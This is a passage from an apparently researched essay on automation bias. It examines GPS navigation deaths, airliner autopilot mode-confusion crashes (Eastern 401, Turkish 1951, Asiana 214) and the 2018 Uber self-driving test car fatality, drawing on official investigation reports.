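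Wrongly listing a good road as a dirt track does much less harm, because the software avoids the road and the driver loses a few minutes without noticing. But the software looks for the route with the shortest estimated travel time, so it favours roads whose travel time it has underestimated. Bad roads can therefore turn up in its routes more often than the map's overall error rate would suggest.

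### A study of 158 incidents

The main study of these accidents is *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (2017), by Lin, Kuehl and colleagues. They asked police departments and US safety agencies for a database of such incidents and found that none existed. They then turned to newspaper reports, which public health researchers have used to study other events with no official count, such as collisions between wheelchairs and cars.

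They searched LexisNexis, a news archive, for English-language reports from 2010 onwards, refining their keywords as they went, and found 408 relevant articles. Removing opinion columns and duplicates left 158 separate incidents. Two researchers trained in geography and computer science classified each incident by seriousness, type, cause and other features. Both rated the same 40 articles to test their consistency. Their agreement on the technological cause was 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

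| Type of incident | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crash involving one vehicle | 51 | 32% |
| Vehicle stranded or stuck | 31 | 20% |
| Crash with another vehicle | 26 | 17% |
| Long detour | 25 | 16% |
| Crash with a pedestrian or cyclist | 13 | 8% |
| Driving on the wrong side of the road | 7 | 4% |
| Trespassing | 5 | 3% |

The incidents killed 52 people, including two children, but more than half involved no death or serious injury. One group of skiers set out for the Alpine resort of La Plagne and arrived in Plagne, a town 715 km away.

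Single-vehicle collisions made up 57% of these crashes, compared with 15% in a representative sample of US crashes. Many of these vehicles had hit walls, buildings or low bridges, as one would expect if the software had sent them down roads that were too narrow or had too little headroom.

The reports gave enough information to identify a technological cause in about 120 incidents. Missing or incorrect map attributes contributed to 64 of these, or 53%. Thirty of the 64 involved physical characteristics of the road, such as surface and width, and 17 involved the clearance under a bridge or other obstacle. The "over 24%" in the paper's summary covers only the 30 incidents involving physical characteristics. Only five incidents involved a missing or incorrect road or other feature. The researchers suspect that map companies add roads to their networks faster than they collect the information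 needed to route people along them safely.

Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, nearly half. In five of these, drivers were using features they didn't need at the time, such as the zoom. Distraction is different from trusting a bad route, since a driver who hits a cyclist while looking at the screen may be on a suitable road, so the 52 deaths are not a count of deaths from automation bias. Reporting may also explain part of the link between distraction and death, because police and journalists probably ask more about the driver's attention when somebody has died.

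Some drivers trusted the device over what they could see. One ignored a "Yield" sign at an unusual junction, where her screen showed only an instruction to go straight, and hit a cyclist. Others may have been misled by the display. Three people drove along railway tracks beside a road, and the researchers think "map matching" was probably involved. This technique hides small errors in the satellite position by moving the car's symbol to the nearest road, so a driver who had turned onto the railway in the dark would have seen the symbol on the road.

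In 37% of the incidents, the reports didn't show whether the driver knew the area. Strangers to the area accounted for 78% of the rest. Strangers also use navigation more, so the figure does not show that they run a higher risk on each trip.

The study drew its sample from the news, and journalists are more likely to report a death than a dented bumper, which would inflate the share of fatal incidents. On the other hand, the sample misses drivers who died alone and left no sign that they had been following a device. Nearly all of the articles (97%) came from five English-speaking countries. The study is good evidence of how navigation goes wrong, but it can't show how often, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how many journeys went well.

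### Bridges that were on the map and not on the ground

On 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson was driving home from his daughter's ninth birthday party in Hickory, North Carolina. It was dark and rainy, and he didn't know the neighbourhood. The news site Mahoning Matters reports that Google Maps gave him a route over a bridge that had partly collapsed in 2013. His Jeep fell 20 feet into a creek, and he drowned.

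State troopers said the collapsed bridge had no barriers or warning signs (Schoenbaum, 2023, *A man allegedly drove off a collapsed bridge and because of Google*). The Highway Patrol said barricades normally blocked the bridge but had been removed after vandals damaged them. Neither state nor local officials maintained the bridge, and the original developer's company had dissolved.

Other people knew about the collapse, but Paxson had no practical way to learn of it. In September 2020, a Hickory resident used the app's editing feature to report that Google Maps was directing drivers over the missing bridge. Google confirmed in a November email that it had her report and was reviewing it. Paxson's widow, who is suing the company, claims that it took no further action. Her lawyers also told the local broadcaster WSOC-TV that other map providers did not show the road as passable. If so, checking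 a second app would have revealed the discrepancy, but few people would compare maps for a ten-minute drive home. As with the target record for the school in Minab, someone had noticed the error years earlier, but the correction had not reached the data in use.

Three men on their way to a wedding died in a similar way near Bareilly in northern India on 24 November 2024, when their car fell from an unfinished bridge over the Ramganga river. Floods had brought down part of the bridge earlier that year, and a police officer said the GPS had not been updated to show the damage, according to The Week's *UP 3 killed as car falls into Ramganga river from under-construction bridge* (2024).

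Local people knew about the bridge and avoided it, but the men came from elsewhere. BBC's *A fatal car crash in India sparks concerns over Google Maps* reports that there were no barricades or signs. OHeraldo's *UP Police Book Engineers, Google Maps Official After Car Falls Off Under-Construction* reports that a thin wall had once blocked the way, but someone had broken it. A local official quoted by Gulf News said that the open approach road had misled the victims. The open road was consistent with the map, and it would normally be good evidence that the bridge was complete.

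The time of the crash is uncertain. The Week puts it at around 10 am, but Gulf News reports that villagers found the wreck "the following morning", which implies that the car fell at night. 10 am may be when the police heard about the crash. In daylight, the driver would have had a better chance of noticing the broken edge, though perhaps not in time to stop.

Police opened a case against four road engineers and an unnamed Google official. The road department then built a wall across the entrance and put up barricades and signs. ETV Bharat's *Bareilly Bridge Accident* reports that Google removed the route four days after the crash and that the findings of an official investigation had gone to the government.

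Ashish Nair, a former Google Maps employee, explained to the BBC why such errors can last. Google learns about changes from the movement of users' phones and from reports by users and governments. It cannot deal with millions of complaints a day, so it prioritizes those about heavy traffic and those from the authorities. A map operator then checks satellite images and other sources before changing the map. Under this system, a missing bridge on a quiet road gets low priority. Phone signals may not help much either, because their absence doesn't show whether a road is impassable or just unused.

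Neither accident is a good example of automation bias. Paxson had no visible warning, and the three men apparently had none unless they arrived in daylight.

### Warnings in Death Valley

On 1 August 2009, Alicia Sanchez, a 28-year-old nurse, left Las Vegas with her son Carlos for an overnight trip to Death Valley National Park. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Boy’s death in Death Valley National Park leaves questions*, she turned onto a gravel road that required four-wheel drive, which her Jeep had. Shortly afterwards she changed a flat tyre, then drove almost to the end of the 30-mile road. Where the road bent sharply right, she went left onto a track that was not on the park's maps. The Jeep sank into a collapsed animal burrow and got stuck.

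Temperatures in the park reached 119°F (48°C) over the next few days. Carlos died on the fifth day, and a ranger found his mother, severely dehydrated, on the sixth. *Boy, 11, dies after getting stranded in Death Valley*, an Associated Press report in the Nevada Appeal, gives Carlos's age as 11, but park officials cited by Sierra Wave said he was six.

Knudson reports in *Death by GPS in the desert* that Sanchez told the ranger she had been following her GPS unit. She could see the gravel, the flat tyre and the faint track, which were signs that the road was rough. They were weaker evidence that it was the wrong road, since rough roads are common in the park and she was going camping. She had no paper map or compass to check the device against.

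A park spokesman said at the time that officials did not know whether the GPS was wrong or Sanchez had misread it. Charlie Callagan, the ranger who came up with the phrase "death by GPS", later looked for the road in the maps that the major navigation companies used. His comment in KPBS's *The GPS* (2011), "This isn't right," suggests that he found it there. He and an employee of TomTom, a navigation company, then changed or deleted more than 150 roads in the company's maps of Death Valley. An outdated map is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the stranding.

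Donna Cooper's case is clearer. In July 2010, she and her family asked their device for the shortest route home from Death Valley. It directed them onto "a little path" and then told them to turn left where, Cooper said, "There was nothing there." They went round in circles for hours, and a helicopter found them alive after three days. Cooper kept following the instructions even though they contradicted what she could see through the windscreen, which looks like automation bias, at least at first. Once the family was lost, the device may have been their only guide, so continuing to use it was more reasonable.

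Drivers looking for a residential street in the Swiss town of Herisau kept getting stuck on a steep gravel road that was closed to vehicles. *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, an article from Switzerland's national research funder (SNSF), says that they followed their devices instead of the signs. This is automation bias in the strict sense, an error of commission, because they acted on the devices' directions despite contrary evidence.

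### Gang territory in Rio de Janeiro

In February 2025, news outlets reported that navigation apps had led tourists and ride-share passengers in Rio de Janeiro into favelas (poor neighbourhoods) controlled by drug gangs. Several people were shot dead. The OECD's *Fatal GPS Misdirection in Rio's Favelas*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, collects these reports and attributes the harm to the software's "malfunction or misrouting".

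The software may have found the fastest route, as its designers intended, so "malfunction" is probably the wrong word. Nothing in the entry suggests that the roads were closed or missing. The software lacked information about who controlled the streets. The entry has a machine-written summary and no details of individual cases, so it doesn't show what the drivers could see. A tourist might notice nothing unusual until it was too late to turn round, whereas a local driver might have known to stay away.

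This gap is harder to fill than one involving a missing bridge, because gang boundaries can move, and a company that marked whole neighbourhoods as dangerous would also steer taxis and deliveries away from the people who live there.

### Adding danger to the cost of a road

Lin and colleagues suggested that map companies leave a road out of their networks until they have good data on its type and clearance height. A milder option is to add a time penalty to roads with missing data. In the earlier example, a ten-minute penalty for an unknown surface would raise the back road's estimated time from 22 minutes to 32, and the software would choose the main road. Drivers would have longer journeys wherever the unknown road was in fact a good one.

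Lin's dissertation, *Understanding and Mitigating New Risks in Location-Aware Technologies* (2021), describes an attempt to supply the missing safety information with a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort roads by risk. The work used data from Croatia, Greece, Slovenia and the Netherlands. The dissertation gives an example in which Google Maps recommended the faster and more dangerous of two routes. But the classifier relies on map data that also has gaps, more in some countries than in others.

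Researchers at the University of St. Gallen later used the same news-based method to study 90 incidents from 2010 to 2023, mainly for their effects on traffic and residents. According to the SNSF article, half of the traffic disruptions were jams, and a third came from heavy vehicles on often unsuitable roads. The team found that closing a street to through traffic tends to push the cars into the next neighbourhood. It suggested telling drivers more about each route and letting them choose.

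Route options help only if drivers know what each one involves. One Canadian couple in the 2017 study chose the "shortest path" option, which took them onto a little-maintained road in rural Nevada. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died. Lin and colleagues recommend warning drivers when an option may lead through unsafe areas. They also say that the general reminders to pay attention that many devices show at start-up are known to be ineffective.

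In 2023, the National Park Service repeated older advice that GPS navigation can be unreliable in Death Valley and that visitors should carry an up-to-date road map.

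## Airliners whose automation had stopped doing what the crew expected

Unlike drivers following a satnav, airline pilots hand much of the control of their vehicle to automation and have to notice if it stops working as they expect. In accidents in 1972, 2009 and 2013, the crew believed the automation was holding the aircraft's height or speed when it wasn't. Working instruments showed the true height and speed throughout, but the pilots noticed the problem too late.

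### How a mode can change unnoticed

An autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a height, a heading or a flight path. An autothrottle moves the thrust levers, which set the engine power. Each has several modes.

An airliner's speed depends on both the autothrottle and the autopilot, because an aircraft speeds up if it gets more power or lowers its nose. *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport* (2010), the Dutch Safety Board's official report on the 2009 accident, describes how the two systems control speed on the Boeing 737. In cruise and on approach, the autothrottle controls speed by changing the power. In some climbs and descents, the power stays at a set level and the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. If a pilot switches off the autopilot in such a descent and the power stays where it is, only the pilot is controlling the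 speed.

A mode can change when a pilot selects another one, when the aircraft meets a preset condition, or when a pilot pushes against the controls. Similarly, a driver who brushes the brake pedal cancels cruise control, and a small light on the dashboard may be the only sign. On a modern airliner, the sign is usually a word at the top of the main flight display, and that word can change without a sound.

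### Eastern 401 and the missing altitude hold

On the night of 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was approaching Miami when the green light for the nose wheel failed to come on because both its bulbs had burned out. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, flew west over the unlit Everglades and engaged the autopilot while they dealt with the light.

The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc* (1973) explains how a push or pull on the control wheel could cancel the Lockheed L-1011's altitude hold. The force needed was 15 or 20 pounds, depending on which of two computers was in use. The autopilot stayed on, but it then only held the nose at a steady angle and followed any light pressure on the wheel. No warning appeared; a light on the panel went out, and the letters "ALT" disappeared from the pilots' displays.

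| Seconds before impact | Aircraft and instruments | People |
|---|---|---|
| 288 | A slight jolt starts a 100-foot loss of height | The captain is sending the second officer below to look at the nose wheel |
| 160 | Engine power starts to fall and the aircraft begins its final descent | The captain and first officer are discussing the light fitting |
| 94 | A half-second chime signals that the aircraft is 250 feet off its selected height | Nobody mentions it |
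| 32 | The controller's radar display has just shown 900 feet | He asks how things are going, and the crew ask to turn back |
| 7 | The aircraft is turning left, close to the ground | The first officer says, "We did something to the altitude" |

The crash killed 99 of the 176 people aboard, and two more died later of their injuries. The board thought the captain might have leaned on the wheel as he turned to speak to the second officer. It also believed that one of the pilots had deliberately reduced power because the aircraft was flying too fast. Because altitude hold was off, the autopilot did not raise the nose to stay at 2,000 feet, and the reduced power made the aircraft descend. Survivors said the flight had felt normal until the aircraft hit the ground.

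The controller had some reason not to raise the alarm, since his equipment sometimes showed a wrong height for up to three radar sweeps and the crew sounded untroubled. The board still thought that anyone in the system who saw an apparent danger had a responsibility to mention it.

The board gave the probable cause as the "failure of the flightcrew to monitor the flight instruments" in the last four minutes and to detect the descent in time. It added that the landing gear had distracted the crew. It also found that the captain had not made sure one pilot was always watching the flight. More generally, it wrote of "overreliance" on automatic equipment as that equipment became more dependable.

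The board criticised training more mildly. Eastern did not allow its pilots to fly in the mode the autopilot had switched to, so they had little experience of it, and this crew did not know how little force would change the aircraft's path. The board still called the training programme adequate, but wanted more checks on students' progress. It did not list the quiet loss of altitude hold as a design fault.

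*Lockheed Model L-1011*, a later summary by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes the event as an "autopilot disconnection". This is misleading because the autopilot was still engaged, and a pilot who checked its lever would have found it in the usual position.

### Turkish Airlines 1951 and the false landing

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed in a field 1.5 km short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine of the 135 people aboard. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing a signal off the ground. The left one was showing −8 feet. The autothrottle used the left altimeter and would switch to the right one only if the left system registered a fault, which it did not.

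Just before touchdown, the 737's autothrottle closes the throttles in a mode called "retard flare". According to the Dutch Safety Board, this mode starts when four conditions hold at once:

- The radio height is below 27 feet.
- The flaps are out by more than 12.5 degrees.
- The autothrottle is in a mode that controls speed.
- The aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor climbing or descending to one.

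The false reading met the first condition while the aircraft was at 2,000 feet, and the crew's normal preparations for landing met the others. The throttles closed, and "RETARD" appeared on both pilots' displays. The autopilot, which was using the right-hand altimeter, which was correct, kept raising the nose to stay on the path to the runway, and the aircraft eventually slowed.

For about a minute, the word "RETARD" was the only indication that the autothrottle would no longer hold the selected speed. Air traffic control had lined the aircraft up close to the airport without sending it lower, so it had to slow down and descend to the glide path from above, which made idle power look normal. At 750 feet, the speed dropped below the selected 144 knots. Over the next 24 seconds, the airspeed indicators showed it falling further. At 126 knots, the frame around the airspeed figure changed colour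 and flashed, and the artificial horizon showed the nose getting too high. Nobody reacted until the control columns shook at about 460 feet to warn of a stall.

During those seconds the crew were finishing the landing checklist. In such poor visibility, the airline's rules required them to complete it by 1,000 feet or abandon the approach. The first officer was flying the route under supervision, so the captain was teaching as well as monitoring. A third pilot, who was there to catch mistakes, was passing a message to the cabin crew.

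The first officer responded to the stall warning by pushing the thrust levers forward, but the captain then took over the controls. The autothrottle was still on and pulled the levers back to idle. Nobody selected full power until nine seconds after the warning, when the aircraft had already stalled.

The board concluded that the faulty altimeter had led the autothrottle to cut power too soon. It attributed the stall to "a failure of monitoring the airspeed and pitch attitude of the aircraft" and to the incorrect recovery. It described the accident as a "convergence of circumstances". It also criticised European training rules, which did not require pilots to keep practising recovery from a stall warning after qualifying on an aircraft type.

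The safety pilot had mentioned the altimeter failure about 70 seconds before the stall warning, and the captain had confirmed it. But neither the pilots' training nor the manuals they used in flight explained how the failure could affect the autothrottle.

In 2004 Boeing's safety review board had discussed two flights on which the same mode had started at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. The company decided that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to intervene. The Dutch board thought Boeing should have told airlines about it, but acknowledged that few such cases had been reported and that pilots often failed to report altimeter faults.

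Some evidence supports Boeing's view. The same aircraft had similar trouble on each of the two days before the accident, and the crews continued safely after disconnecting the automation. Crews on four later flights did the same. But those four aircraft were already on the glide path in stable approaches, and their pilots may have heard about the Amsterdam crash. The evidence suggests that an unhurried crew can usually cope with the fault, but Boeing had assumed more than that.

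Duvar English's *Boeing's responsibility 'buried' in safety report on fatal 2009 Turkish Airlines crash* relays a New York Times report that "risky design choices and faulty safety assessments" by Boeing contributed to the crash. The Dutch board discussed Boeing's 2004 decision at length, so "buried" is too strong a word for it. But the design's assumption about how pilots would respond was a recurring problem. After two crashes of the later 737 MAX, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said in 2019 that the pilots had not responded as the manufacturer and the regulator had expected.

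### Asiana 214 and the autothrottle on hold

Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 with 307 people aboard, hit a seawall at San Francisco airport on 6 July 2013, and three passengers died. The weather was good, but the radio signal that guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service. The pilot flying was a captain training on the 777. According to the NTSB's board meeting slides, *Operational Factors*, outside a simulator he had never made a visual approach without that signal, and he was "stressed" about it.

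According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the aircraft was too high, and the pilot selected "flight level change" mode to get it down faster. This mode takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the aircraft started to climb. The pilot switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. The autothrottle changed to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control speed. The pilot was now flying by hand with the engines at idle, and he was not controlling the speed either.

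The safety magazine HindSight (2014) describes how the word "HOLD" appeared in green in front of each pilot. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed it. The instructor was probably focused on the flaps when the trainee chose the first mode, and the trainee did not call out the selection.

At 500 feet the airspeed was 137 knots, exactly right for landing, so a glance at it alone would have been reassuring. But the speed was dropping fast, the thrust levers were at idle, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700, a rate that would bring it to the ground in 25 seconds. Soon the lights beside the runway also showed that it was too low. The crew noticed the problem at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft was no longer able to.

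The autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed if both flight directors, which display steering guidance, had been off at the same moment. The instructor loosely followed an informal practice at Asiana of turning both off and then his own back on, but the two were never off together. The autothrottle could also "wake up" and add power if the aircraft got too slow, but only if the autothrottle was disconnected, not if it was in HOLD. An instructor had demonstrated this feature to the trainee in a simulator, and the trainee told investigators he was "astonished" by it, according to an article from the trade publisher Informa Markets. He did not know that it would not work in HOLD.

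The probable cause has four parts, all concerning the crew:

- They mismanaged the descent.
- The pilot flying unintentionally switched off automatic speed control.
- They did not monitor the airspeed adequately.
- They were late to abandon the landing.

The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectancy, workload, fatigue and "automation reliance". The first contributing factor it listed was the "complexities of the autothrottle and autopilot flight director systems", which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately. It said this made a mode error more likely. It also criticised the trainee's preparation for visual approaches and the instructor's supervision.

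The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) says the pilot had a "faulty mental model" of the automation, and recommends simpler design and better training. Asiana's policy of using as much automation as possible had also given him little practice at flying by hand. Military Aerospace's *NTSB* (2014) quotes the board's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, as saying that the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted".

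Boeing denied that its automation had contributed and pointed to the 777's safety record, while Asiana accepted the finding on complexity, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Both companies had an interest in the positions they took. HindSight reports that many of the 777 pilots interviewed by investigators did not know the autothrottle could go dormant. This is the best evidence against Boeing, because such widespread confusion suggests a problem with the manuals or the aircraft rather than one pilot's poor training or mistake. The NTSB asked the FAA for a special review of how the 777 controls airspeed.

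### Omission and mode confusion

These were errors of omission because the crews failed to add power or raise the nose when the automation gave no effective warning. The label fits loosely, since Eastern's crew missed a chime and the Turkish crew missed a flashing display. The pilots' own actions, such as reducing power, also contributed, but they were not acting on a wrong output from the automation, such as an instruction to descend or slow down.

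Misunderstanding what mode the automation is in is different from trusting a wrong output. The second officer of the Royal Majesty trusted a false position. The airliner crews had the correct speed and height in front of them but thought the automation was doing part of the flying that it wasn't. The crew of the Manawanui made the opposite mistake, since they didn't know that their autopilot was on. The Turkish flight did have a wrong output, a height reading of −8 feet, but the pilots recognised it as a fault, while the autothrottle acted on it.

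The two problems need different remedies. Comparing the Royal Majesty's two position receivers would have exposed the error, but another airspeed indicator would have given the Asiana crew no new information. They needed to know that the autothrottle was no longer controlling speed, or to check the speed in case it wasn't.

All three crews checked too little, which is consistent with automation complacency. But they were busy and their lapses lasted minutes at most, so the lapses had little to do with the gradual loss of attention that occurs on a long, quiet watch. The Turkish pilots had less chance than the other crews to understand the mode their automation was in, because nobody had told them that a faulty altimeter could trigger it.

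A low-speed alarm can warn a crew even if they have misunderstood the automation's mode. The Dutch Safety Board recommended that Boeing and the regulators assess the use of an audible alarm. The 777 already had a low-speed alert, but Boeing had designed it for cruising flight, where the crew has more height in which to recover. After the Asiana crash, the NTSB called for an alert designed for the approach, which would account for the aircraft's speed, its height and the time its engines need to respond.

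## The Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in 2018

The operator of a self-driving test car has little to do except watch, unlike an airline pilot, who does part of the flying even when the automation is on. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car owned by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down for five of the previous six seconds.

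The official account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. The system had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and could drive only on routes that Uber had mapped in advance. That night the car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop that Uber's test cars had driven about 50,000 times.

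### The last 5.6 seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the system classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, changing several times | Nowhere, or along the lane to the left |
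| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path; the system recognises an emergency and starts a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Into the car's path; the wait ends and an alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | No change | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

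Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had already slowed slightly, but at least until the final moments it was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg.

The NTSB found that the car was travelling at 44.3 mph and was about 350 feet (107 metres) away when it first detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before impact. Police tests of the road surface imply that it could have stopped from that speed in about 70 feet (21 metres), a fifth of the distance available. Some accounts give slightly different timings because they rely on an early report that the final one replaced. For example, Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* puts the start of the emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact.

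### How the system kept losing her path

The system predicted an object's path from its recent positions and from a "goal" that depended on its classification. It generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it could predict the same for a bicycle. An unknown object had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

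Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions. Suppose a car's sensors record two positions of a woman walking across the road, and a line through them leads into the car's lane. If the system reclassifies her at the second position, it discards the first and can't work out her direction of travel from the one that remains. It then has to rely on the usual goal for her new classification, which for a bicycle is to continue along the lane.

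The system tracked Herzberg until the crash, but it repeatedly changed her label. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was crossing the road. When a label lasted long enough for the system to make a prediction, the goal assigned with that label was wrong.

Even if the system had classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, reported that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. This is broadly correct. The system could detect people away from crosswalks, but it did not give them the goal of crossing the road. It might still have predicted that Herzberg would cross, based on her speed and direction, if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

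Uber had not prepared its software for jaywalkers, although it knew that people jaywalk. Its training course for operators used motorised dummies to simulate jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones on the road.

After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation, the new software identified Herzberg from 290 feet away and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The result is encouraging but limited evidence, because Uber already knew what the software would have to detect.

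### A one-second wait, and brakes that were switched off

Uber worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that weren't there. It therefore programmed a one-second wait, called "action suppression", for any emergency that seemed to need braking beyond set limits. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The car didn't alert her when the wait started, so she had to notice the danger herself.

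After the wait, if the car could still avoid a collision within its braking limits, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If it couldn't, it sounded an alarm and slowed down gradually. The system would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe, although a slower impact is usually less deadly.

The wait made less difference than it might seem, because the braking limits were also strict. The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road, and could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. It needed 1.4 seconds to reach its braking limit, but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. By a rough calculation, braking within these limits from the start of the emergency would have reduced the speed at impact to about 35 mph instead of 39. The system lost far more time in the 4.4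 seconds before the emergency began, when it failed to predict her path.

The Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking could both detect pedestrians and might have done better, but Uber's system turned them off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

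Volvo simulated the crash with this equipment switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact. The car missed her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a good result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and found that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

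The technical conflict was real but solvable. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should control the brakes. The NTSB criticized Uber for switching off the Volvo equipment without fully replacing what it could do, but did not object to switching it off in itself.

### The operator's job

Uber's rules required Vasquez to watch the road and the driving system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard. She had completed at least three weeks of training. The NTSB counted 73 earlier runs of this route with the system driving, a total of more than 800 miles.

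The operator had to take over from the system once that evening, about 19 minutes before the crash, when an alert told her that it was disengaging. She took control three seconds later. An operator who gets such alerts may start to assume that nothing is wrong when there is no alert, much as the officers of the Royal Majesty did with their position alarm. But the system gave alerts when it was about to disengage or detected a fault, and it reported no sensor or system failures during the crash trip, even though it misjudged what was in front of the car.

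Vasquez's personal phone was a much more obvious problem. About 15 minutes before setting off, she put it at the bottom of the centre console, out of the camera's view. Records show that her account streamed a television programme from 9:16 pm to 9:59 pm, which covers the whole trip. Video of her face shows that she looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, enough time for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile. It came on the first lap, on the same road where Herzberg later died.

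She instead told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet's data show no activity at the time. According to Green's *Death By Uber 4*, a critique of the investigation, she said she was using Slack, a messaging app, to communicate with Uber's base as part of her job. Whether Uber had given her a reason to look down matters for assigning blame, but in either case she was not watching the road.

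Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then introduced the tablet, which made recording easier, and combined the two jobs so that it could run more cars. Vasquez began her training in the second role and switched to working alone in October. The remaining operator now had more to do, and occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The change also removed the person most likely to notice if the operator got out a phone. Beene and Levin note that Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, used two people. With Volvo's automatic braking off and no second operator, Vasquez was the last safeguard, as Transport Topics noted in its report on the board's meeting.

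Uber could have discovered what she was doing, because every test car had a camera facing the driver's seat. But supervisors rarely watched the videos, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked hers. In the fourth quarter of 2017, she had received a reward for her overall performance.

Uber made few checks, yet it caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, which should have worried the company. The official penalty was dismissal, but Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The company kept no record of how many videos it had checked, so these figures can't show how common the problem was.

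### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the "failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It then listed the contributing factors in this order:

1. Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
2. Its ineffective oversight of operators
3. Its lack of adequate ways to deal with operators' automation complacency
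4. Herzberg's crossing of the road outside a crosswalk while impaired
5. The Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

The board attributed the first three to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The list does not name the faults in the driving software, but the board treated them in its findings as a risk that Uber had failed to manage.

Uber's testing unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in safety management. Uber had a policy of testing operators for drugs, but it had never tested Vasquez, even after the crash. The board found no sign that she was impaired or tired, but it cited the missing tests as evidence that the company didn't enforce its own rules.

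Herzberg's blood contained methamphetamine at a level that strongly suggested impairment. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away, and signs on the central reservation directed pedestrians to it. However, the reservation also had a brick pattern that looked like a path, which the city replaced with rocks after the crash. Arizona required no application or safety plan from companies that tested with a person in the car, and still didn't when the board published its report 20 months after the crash.

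Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, emphasised the company's role more than the board's finding of probable cause did. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes him as saying that the actions of the driving system and the operator were "symptoms of a deeper problem". In a statement reported by Heavy Duty Trucking, he called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of actions and decisions by the organisation.

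### Marc Green's objection

Marc Green, who has worked as an expert witness and writes about human error, agrees with most of the board's analysis but rejects its conclusion. The board accepted that people are very poor at monitoring reliable automation, and that Uber had given Vasquez this task. Green finds it astonishing that the board still named her failure as the probable cause and Uber's failures only as contributing factors. Prosecutors later charged her over the death, and Green thinks they were wrong to do so.

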